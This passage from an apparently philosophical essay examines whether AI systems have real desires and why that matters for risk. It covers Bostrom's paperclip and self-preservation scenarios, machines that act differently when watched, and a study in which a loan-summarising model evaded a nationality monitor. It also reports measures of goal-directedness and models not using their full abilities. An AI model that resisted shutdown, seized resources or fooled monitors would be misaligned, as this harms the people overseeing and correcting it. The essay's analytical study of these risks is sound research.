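2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it.
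3. Answering is an action. Actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals.

They extend the result to desires and plans and call it the "Whole Hog Thesis". They consider each link in steps 2 and 3 a reasonable inference unless there is strong evidence against it, but they don't insist that the links hold by necessity. They are far more confident that ChatGPT answers questions than of any philosophical theory of the mind.

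Spell-checkers are a problem for this method. People also say that a spell-checker suggests words, and suggesting looks like an action, so the same links would give Norvig's program an intention and a goal. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people take this description back once they learn how little the program does. But then facts about a system's internal workings can overturn the observation, so anyone assessing ChatGPT has to examine its internal workings too.

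They are sceptical about looking there. Researchers may find the image that most strongly activates some part of a network and call that part a dog-snout detector, but the image is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers decided that it showed a snout. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever someone thought of Aristotle, nobody would conclude that the person was thinking about Argentina. This is a good reason to be careful about labels, but it is a weaker objection to the Othello experiment, where the researchers used their interpretation to predict what would happen when they changed the network, and the prediction could have been wrong.

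To the objection that desire requires pleasure, Cappelen and Dever reply that people want things without it. One of them, Dever, wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done so. They add that if desire did require pleasure, they would conclude that language models feel pleasure. The logic also works in the other direction. If answering a question requires desire and desire requires pleasure, then

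P(ChatGPT feels pleasure) ≥ P(ChatGPT answers questions).

If the argument is right, someone who is 95% sure that the machine answers questions must be at least 95% sure that it feels pleasure. But if they give pleasure only a 5% chance, they must be at least 95% sure that the machine doesn't answer questions in the full sense. The argument doesn't settle which opinion they should give up, so the reply about desires without pleasure is better.

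### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject Cappelen and Dever's starting observation. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, that language models have none, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement is false, although it would be true on the interpretation her listeners find more natural. So her intention helps determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions, which consist in connections between internal representations and behaviour and don't have to be deliberate.

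Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even the right internal states. Software splits text into tokens that needn't match units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same code whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers train the models to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. The same type of network can also learn from protein data or brain scans, and it has no information about which kind of data it is receiving. People see meaning in the output for the same reason they would see it in an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it.

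The argument from tokens is weaker than it looks, because the code for "bat" is the same only at the start. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates a word's numbers using the words before it, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a story about cricket than in a story about caves. With no context, there may be no fact about which bat the model means. That would make the sentence ambiguous, which is a less serious problem than being meaningless.

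Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more general argument, which resembles Dretske's point about calculators. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning. But meaning normally affects the statistics. If "rain" meant sunshine, people would stop writing that they took an umbrella because of the rain. To keep the statistics the same, the philosophers have to change what the words mean without changing what anybody writes. A similar argument could be made about a brain, since a philosopher could imagine different outside causes for the same signals.

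Dogs have desires without producing sentences, so the models could want things even if their outputs were meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models have no intentions matters more here, and their own definition makes it hard to maintain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a rhyming word and then writes a line that leads to it, an internal state is steering its behaviour towards an outcome. They could reply that the state represents only a string of characters, but it would still be an intention to produce that string. The reply is also less convincing for features that respond alike to English, French and Chinese.

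## Whether a machine needs real desires to be dangerous

Suppose Searle is right that no computer believes or wants anything, however well it plans. His last step is to conclude that there is no real danger of superintelligent computers killing everybody on their own. A little probability theory makes clear what this step needs. If "harm" means that a machine kills people on a huge scale without anyone having told it to, then

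P(harm) = P(harm | desires) × P(desires) + P(harm | no desires) × P(no desires).

Searle's premises make P(desires) equal to 0 and P(no desires) equal to 1, which leaves

P(harm) = P(harm | no desires).

Searle's conclusion is reassuring only if this number is tiny. The absence of malice doesn't make it tiny, because many things kill without malice. MIRI gives the example of invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction simply by being better at seizing limited resources. Searle's premises support a narrower conclusion, that no computer will *intentionally* set out to destroy people, but in his review he treats the two conclusions as the same.

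Hibbard argued that the danger lies in behaviour, using self-driving cars as an example. Google had to make them safe whether or not a car could be conscious. He expected far greater danger from computers that ran the world economy and kept everybody constant company. Such a computer might tamper with the source of the approval it was built to seek. For example, a companion program that scores points when users say they are satisfied could raise its score by making them easier to please.

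Hibbard also said that Searle had it backwards when he wrote that, unless a machine's inner processes are right, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". That is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and reproducing movements isn't enough to reproduce thinking. But behaviour is highly relevant to whether a machine is dangerous, because the car can hit a pedestrian whatever its inner processes are.

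Four years before Searle's review, Chalmers (2010) set this kind of objection aside in *The Singularity*. He was assessing the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent machines, and so on until they were far beyond us. Searle would object that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no intelligence. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he stipulates that intelligence is to be measured "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions", because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

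Chalmers doesn't use his stipulation to show that a computer has a mind, which no stipulation could do. It also covers only intelligence. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* asks why an intelligent machine should have desires, when it might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without any. So anyone who fears such a machine has to explain what in it would play the role that desires play in people.

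### Z-desires

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the Chinese room argument, but he designed his reply to succeed even if the argument is sound. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly. Häggström asks what such a duplicate would contain.

If a computer emulated a woman's whole brain, Searle would say that she has beliefs and desires and the computer has none. But the emulation copies the workings of her brain, so it must contain structures that correspond to whatever gives her those beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these structures "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", after "zombie", the philosophers' name for an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If the woman can come to want Manchester United to win next year's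 Premier League, or to want to wipe out humanity, the computer can form the corresponding z-desire. Häggström concludes that Searle must either accept this or take back his admission.

A z-desire is motivation in the functional sense, under a name that concedes to Searle everything he says about the felt sense.

Häggström realised that brain emulation might seem far-fetched, so he added an example from ordinary chess programs. Such a program rates the positions it might reach, using a formula with many adjustable numbers. It plays fast games against versions of itself and keeps the numbers used by the winning versions. For example, the formula might add a fraction of a pawn's value for a rook on a file (a column of the board) with none of the program's own pawns on it, and another fraction for each piece lined up against a weak enemy pawn. In one position, moving a second rook to the c-file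 would earn both bonuses.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a rook on a clear file | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bonus for a piece lined up against a weak pawn | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Value of doubling the rooks on the c-file | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Value of the best alternative move | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Move the program makes | The alternative | Doubling the rooks |

The program now tends to double its rooks on the c-file in positions like this, although nobody told it to and neither bonus is specific to the c-file. On Searle's view, the program only z-chooses the move in a game it only z-plays, but the rooks still end up on the c-file. Häggström therefore calls the z prefix "utterly inconsequential".

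Häggström then discusses Bostrom's example of a machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is superintelligent, it works out that people will try to stop it from turning the Milky Way into paperclips, and it forms the z-desire to remove them. If a chess program can acquire a z-desire about rooks without supervision, he sees no reason why a much more capable machine couldn't acquire this one.

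### What Bostrom means by a goal

Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) doesn't depend on felt desires. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals would make the same intermediate goals useful, including staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

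Bostrom says little about what it takes to have a goal. He writes that for an agent to have a set of motivations, they may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes", which is close to a functional definition of motivation. He also allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and he suggests the more neutral term "optimization process" for such a system.

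He also avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person feels and can sometimes resist through willpower. He points out that most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

One of Bostrom's footnotes describes a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. This sounds harmless, but after making them the machine could still increase the probability that it had succeeded by checking them again. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check finds and fixes nine out of ten remaining mistakes. The probability of success after n checks is

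1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ,

so it rises from 0.99 to 0.999, then to 0.9999, and never reaches 1. If checking costs nothing and the machine has nothing better to do, it will go on checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, for as long as it can. It does this without any anxiety about paperclips.

Bostrom explicitly includes the condition about trade-offs. Suppose success is worth one point and each check deducts 0.001 points. The first check is worthwhile because it adds 0.009 to the expected score before the deduction. The second would add only 0.0009, less than the deduction, so the machine stops. Whether the machine keeps acquiring resources therefore depends on exactly what it maximises, and this would also be true if it had real desires.

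A functional goal therefore meets Bostrom's requirement, but most functional goals are harmless, such as a satellite navigator's stored destination. For a machine to have a reason to preserve itself, its goal must extend some way into the future. The machine must also be able to work out that being switched off would frustrate the goal, and have some means of preventing the shutdown. Bostrom adds that an agent without advanced technology, or with powerful competitors, may not find it worthwhile to gather resources without limit.

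### Aims that nobody programmed

Searle accepted that people could program robots to kill. He disagreed with Bostrom about whether a machine could acquire a lethal aim that nobody gave it. If it couldn't, people would need to worry only about what other people told machines to do.

People can program a machine to do something they didn't intend. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its defective code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. Every trade resulted from instructions that people had written, but nobody at the firm intended the losses.

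Harm like this can also happen when the code has no bugs. In a reply that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values, even if people care about one of them. Suppose a farm program decides what percentage w of a river to use for irrigation, and its objective counts only the harvest, which is 10√w tonnes. Using 81% of the river gives 90 tonnes, and using all of it gives 100. The program drains the river to gain the last ten tonnes because its objective doesn't include the fish.

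Searle could fairly call both cases accidents. Neither program was aiming at the harm, even in the functional sense, and neither would try to stop anyone from switching it off. The chess program, however, steers towards having its rooks on the c-file. Its z-desire about rooks serves the aim of winning, which the programmers supplied, so it fits the rule about new desires in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. But in the paperclip story too, people supply the final goal, and the machine derives subgoals that nobody wanted.

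A queen sacrifice is a closer parallel to the paperclip story than the chess program's preference for the c-file. Self-play had fixed that preference before the game began, whereas the paperclip machine works out for itself that people are in the way. A programmer may set a queen's value at nine pawns, but a chess program will still give up its queen if its search during the game finds that checkmate follows.

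The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to saying that these programs try to win. After training, a chess bot gets no reward for winning. It doesn't know that the boards it receives come from the same game, and it doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes or look for more games to win. The point about reward is weak, because an animal that learned to press a bar for food can still want food when nobody is training it. The other observations show how narrow the bot's goal is. The bot has no moves outside the game, so it could not stop a person from unplugging it.

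The chess example therefore answers Searle on one point, because it shows that a machine can acquire an aim, in the functional sense, that no conscious programmer intended. Brain emulation supports the same point. Suppose engineers copied the brain of a gentle clerk, and people then treated the copy so badly for a year that it formed a z-desire for revenge, just as the clerk might have formed a real one. The engineers wouldn't have intended it to form that z-desire.

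Neither example shows that a machine is likely to z-want to remove humanity. How likely this is depends on the machine's goal, how much of the world it can model and what it has the power to do. Heylighen argues that orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't apply to intelligence in the real world because of the frame problem, a computer's difficulty in working out which of countless facts are relevant to what it is doing. If he is right, Bostrom's scenario fails whether or not the computer has real desires. Agents that finish long software jobs already cope with some of this difficulty, though mostly inside computers, where far fewer things can go wrong unexpectedly than in a city.

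*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it "a common misconception" that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. It also quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Searle's argument doesn't justify confidence that the risk is zero, and showing that he is wrong wouldn't establish how large it is.

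### Where real desires would make a difference

Blame depends on more than the outcome. If a paperclip machine with only z-desires killed people, there would be nobody in the machine to resent or punish. Responsibility would fall on the people who built or used it, and if they hadn't intended the deaths, their fault would be recklessness or negligence, not murder. Even a real desire might not make the machine blameworthy, since a wolf really wants to eat the sheep and we don't think it has done wrong.

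A machine's moral status depends on whether it can feel anything. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that consciousness is widely regarded as enough for moral status, so people could wrong an AI system that could suffer. In MIRI's comparison, hikers can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, but the answer affects how they ought to treat it. Similarly, switching off a dangerous machine might be right either way, but if the machine could suffer, people would have a reason to do it as gently as possible.

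It is harder to say whether real desires would affect predictions of what a machine will do. They make no difference for a perfect duplicate, which by definition always behaves like the original, but most machines aren't duplicates. One that appears to pursue a goal may only be imitating how people write and act when they have that goal, and may stop when conditions become unfamiliar. Another may have a stored goal and find new ways to achieve it. The two would behave very differently in new conditions, even if neither felt anything.

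A stored goal can also make good behaviour misleading. Bostrom imagines a machine that helps people because this is currently the best way to calculate more digits of pi. If destroying humanity would yield more digits, the machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it could tell when people were monitoring it and change its behaviour in response.

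Consciousness would matter for predicting a system's behaviour if it helped the system to plan. MIRI can't rule out that a machine would need human-like consciousness to plan as well as people do. If so, computers' lack of consciousness would limit what they could do, which would be a much better reason for reassurance than their lack of malice. But Searle can't use this argument, because he admitted that a computer without consciousness might duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour.

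*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that AI systems would be safer if people could prove that the systems weren't conscious and the systems had good reason to believe it. If researchers activated such a system's representation of pain, it could conclude that nothing was being hurt and that it should comply. A system that believed it was conscious might instead decide that its own happiness outweighed everyone else's, and that it would be right to kill all humans. The system's belief about consciousness produces this difference in behaviour, and a z-belief would produce it too. An unconscious machine with the false z-belief that it could suffer might resist its operators as strongly as a machine that could.

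## What tests of goal-directedness find in simple programs and current AI systems

If a machine's goals can make it dangerous even when it doesn't feel them, researchers need a way to tell which machines have goals. A useful test should at least separate a spell-checker from a system that looks for new methods when its old ones fail. Several groups have proposed measures of goal-directedness, but a spell-checker does surprisingly well on most of them.

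### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

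P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

One test compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation was that the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The device explanation was that it followed one of about 10¹⁴ tables of rules, each giving a move for every combination of the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon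 was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

The result can depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation easily beat one in which the triangle was an agent with a single fixed goal, but it lost just as clearly to one in which the agent could change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

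The paper places the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. A spell-checker is similar. The rule "return the candidate with the highest product" and the goal "suggest the likeliest word" both lead to "the" when someone types "teh", so the suggestion doesn't change the odds between the device and agent descriptions. One of the paper's proposals is to give a description that takes k bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If the agent description were 3 bits longer, it would start with an eighth of the device description's weight, and the probability that the spell-checker is an agent would be 1/9, or about 11%.

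Harder cases can change those odds. A spell-checker that looks at each word alone always changes "versatile acress" to "versatile across". If an agent that could read the sentence made the same change one time in 20, seeing this one correction would reduce the probability that the program is an agent from 11% to under 1%.

### Better than guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal explanation with random choice instead of a mechanical rule. They begin with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and work out how a system serving it would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. Then they take the level that best predicts what the system does. For a single decision among n actions, the score is the average of

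ln q − ln(1/n),

where q is the probability that this best prediction gave to the action the system took. For a series of decisions, they add the scores up.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and can tell where the cheese is. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

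A thermostat can also either turn the heating on or turn it off. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the utility function gives 1 point when the room moves towards the setting and −1 when it moves away. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, so q is 1 and the score is again 0.69. A thermostat with the heating jammed on is right only half the time, so assuming any level of competence predicts its behaviour no better than guessing, and the score is 0.

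Suppose a spell-checker always returns the most likely of n candidates, and gets 1 point if that is the word the writer intended and 0 otherwise. Its goal-directedness score is ln n. For the four candidates for "teh" considered earlier, that is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, twice the thermostat's score.

A program like Norvig's can score this high, even though his was right only 75% of the time on one of his tests, because the paper's definition judges a choice by its expected utility given the information the system has. A spell-checker receives "teh" and not the word the writer intended, so always returning the most likely word is the only best policy, provided that its ranking is correct. The paper proves that a uniquely best policy gets the maximum score, which is ln n for each decision. If the program were given the intended word and still got it right only 75% of the time, with its errors spread evenly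 over the other three candidates, it would score only about 0.55.

| System | Aim it is scored on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Getting the cheese | 0.19 |
| Working thermostat | Keeping the room near the setting | 0.69 |
| Thermostat with the heating jammed on | Keeping the room near the setting | 0 |
| Thermostat with the heating jammed on | Making the room as hot as possible | 0.69 |
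| Spell-checker given "teh" | Giving the writer the intended word | 1.39 |
| Program that always changes "teh" to "tea" | Giving the writer the intended word | 1.39 |

The last row follows from the definition, though it looks like a mistake. "Tea" is the least likely of the four candidates, and a system that reliably gets the worst result scores as no less goal-directed than one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

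They interpret the score as an amount of evidence. A thermostat's score of ln 2 means that the goal predicts its choice twice as well as guessing does. Over ten such choices, the goal predicts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as well. A high score shows that a simple system's success is very unlikely to be an accident, but not that the system represents the outcome, since a system that only follows a rule would earn the same score. This is why a thermostat can get the maximum score here, while Orseau and colleagues' test gives it only even odds of being an agent. The maximum also rises with the number of options, so a spell-checker's higher score doesn't make it more of an agent than a thermostat.

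The score also depends on which effects researchers measure. If the utility function simply rewards a system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for "aiming" at them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

A better test would measure effects in the world and vary the obstacles. Suppose there are three routes to publishing an article, and only one, chosen at random, is open each time. An agent that sees which route is open and always takes it scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A program that always tries the same route succeeds a third of the time and scores 0. So the measure can distinguish a fixed routine from a flexible one if the test requires flexibility, but a simple switch that detected the open route would also score 1.10.

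For reasons like this, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour alone can't reveal agency. They propose that an agent's own activity must be able to change the rules by which it processes information. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition, and so does Norvig's spell-checker. A spell-checker that updates its word counts from the corrections people accept would arguably pass, though few people would say it wants anything. This is consistent with the proposal, which claims only that the condition is necessary for agency.

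### Do language models try their best?

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have the ability and not use it. To tell these apart, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test a model on the parts of a task, calculate how well it could do on the whole task, and compare this with how well it does. Their score is

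(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading was off by about 10%. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and they would average 18 if the model made full use of its measuring ability. The model's score would then be 2/3.

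The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task and subtask. Most didn't use their abilities fully, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

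The models ranked in much the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general tendency and not just the quirks of one puzzle. But a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such a background goal could conflict with careful measuring.

A perfect score also wouldn't show that a system has goals. Norvig's program generates, checks and ranks candidates as well together as it does separately, so it should score 1 by this formula. But the score is informative only about systems that could do less than their best, and Norvig's program can't. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

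*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in a task that required it to cross a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

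The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal they had given it. A person who had played many such games might pick up the useless key too.

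A probe trained to read the model's internal map of the grid from its activations identified about 70% of squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the map the probe read out. Many of the model's failures may therefore come from a faulty map rather than from weak pursuit of the goal, although some wrong moves would fit the faulty map by chance. The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker. Changing the activations where the probe had read the map didn't reliably change the model's moves, whereas editing Othello-GPT's internal board did change its predictions.

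### Preferences that don't motivate

The experiments so far gave models a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have preferences of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. To each model's choices they fitted a utility function in which

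P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If μ is 1 for the parrot and 0 for another outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

The larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The models also had preferences that nobody seems to have intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

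Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The results are evidence against the idea that the models' answers are random, but even a simple program can be consistent. A program that ranks words by how often they occur never forms a cycle. If "the" is more common than "ten", and "ten" is more common than "tech", then "the" is more common than "tech". The answers to the open questions are better evidence, although the model is still only naming what it would choose.

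Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised.

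| What the researchers changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. The second rules out the possibility that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. This is a serious problem for the view that the models' rankings reflect what they want. If a woman said she would much rather save a thousand lives than fund a minor policy, we would expect her to write a better essay to save the lives than to fund the policy.

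Other work suggests that the consistency may depend on the kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate, for example, how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. But these were judgements about other people's preferences, so they don't directly contradict the results about the models' own preferences.

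### Did the model believe the sponsor?

Zhou and Ackerman's result has another possible explanation. A promise motivates only those who believe it. A model's expected gain from writing a better essay is roughly

P(promise is true) × increase in the chance of winning × utility of the outcome.

If a model treats the sponsor as fictional, the first factor is 0, so the gain is 0 however much the model wants the outcome. Quality dropped for harmful causes, which suggests that the models gave the consequences some weight, but they may just have reacted to the harmful wording.

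To settle this, researchers would have to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why that is hard in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a method for detecting when an AI system is deliberately misleading somebody requires clear examples of deception and honesty, and researchers often cannot label the examples without first knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

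Prompts can apparently change what a model believes, not only what it says. Suppose a prompt states that the model works for a car company and that the company's new car has passed every safety test. The model assures a customer that the car is safe, but in a new conversation without that prompt, it says the car is dangerous. It may have lied to the customer, or the prompt may have convinced it that the car was safe, in which case it was honest both times. Researchers also often tell models to play a character, which makes it unclear whether an assertion expresses the model's belief or the character's.

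An experimenter can usually change what is at stake for a person while keeping the person's beliefs fixed, because those beliefs formed over a lifetime and are fairly stable, though new information can change them. With a language model, the prompt that offers the incentive may also change the model's beliefs. If it does, the experimenter has to infer both a belief and a desire from one action.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to tell a goal from a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith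 and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, and they recommend changing the situation to see whether the behaviour follows what the model appears to believe. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may be acting on a plan or from habit, and one can watch what it does when its owner looks sceptical.

### The mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that better experiments won't solve the problem, because nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They return to the mouse but take the cheese away. No route is now better than any other, so MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 whatever the mouse does. That is correct as a measure of whether the mouse's behaviour affects how much cheese it gets, but wrong as a measure of what the mouse wants. A man who searches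 his whole house for keys that he left on the train still wants his keys, and the score would not reflect this.

The mouse's exact goal is hard to identify. It could be this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just something yellow. Experiments can rule out some of these, for instance by offering yellow wax, but another slightly different description will always fit the results. This problem applies to people as well as to mice and machines. A woman can want tea without having decided whether green tea would do.

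Adding a second mouse also makes behavior harder to interpret. If each mouse chooses partly by guessing what the other will do, a mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing or could have a poor sense of smell. Telling which requires modeling what each mouse thinks the other thinks, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This matters for AI agents, which increasingly work with people and with one another.

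Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't remove the doubt, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that a network's goal needn't be obvious from its weights, but it is weak evidence that goals can't be found at all. The probes in the grid experiment read activations while the model was working, and did find the approximate location of the goal square.

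Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. As with Abel and colleagues' reference frames, the need to choose a model isn't enough to show this, because anyone who makes the same choices will get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to put AI agents into realistic simulations and watch how they behave over time.

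### Which theories the results can test

An experiment can count against a theory of desire only if the theory implies something about the result. Interpretationism does, because it ties desires to successful prediction. The repeated choices give some support for attributing preferences to language models, but attributing a desire for the outcomes they rank highly leads to the wrong prediction about the essays. A desire to do what the user asks predicts the models' response to direct appeals much better. Interpretationists should therefore be more willing to say that these models want to follow instructions than that they want to save Japanese lives, unless describing the models as devices that react to instructions predicts just as much.

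The two formal measures also suit different versions of interpretationism. Doing better than random choice is easy, so anyone who thought a high score on that measure was enough for desire would have to say that thermostats and spell-checkers have desires. A pure interpretationist might accept this. Doing better than a mechanical rule is closer to the further condition in *AI Wellbeing*, that beliefs and desires must explain a system better than its design does.

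The map inside GPT-OSS-20B gives representationalists some support, but they also need evidence that the map and the goal guide the model's moves, and attempts to change its activations didn't clearly provide it. The unstable beliefs are a problem for both camps. If a model's beliefs last only as long as a prompt, its desires may too, although they would still be desires.

None of the results could have counted against Searle's view, since he accepted that an unconscious machine might behave exactly as a person does. They don't count against Boden's view either, because nothing in the experiments was good or bad for the models in the way that food is good for an animal. If a model had worked much harder for the outcomes it ranked highly, it would have had stronger motivation in the functional sense, but Boden and Searle could still have said that it didn't care.
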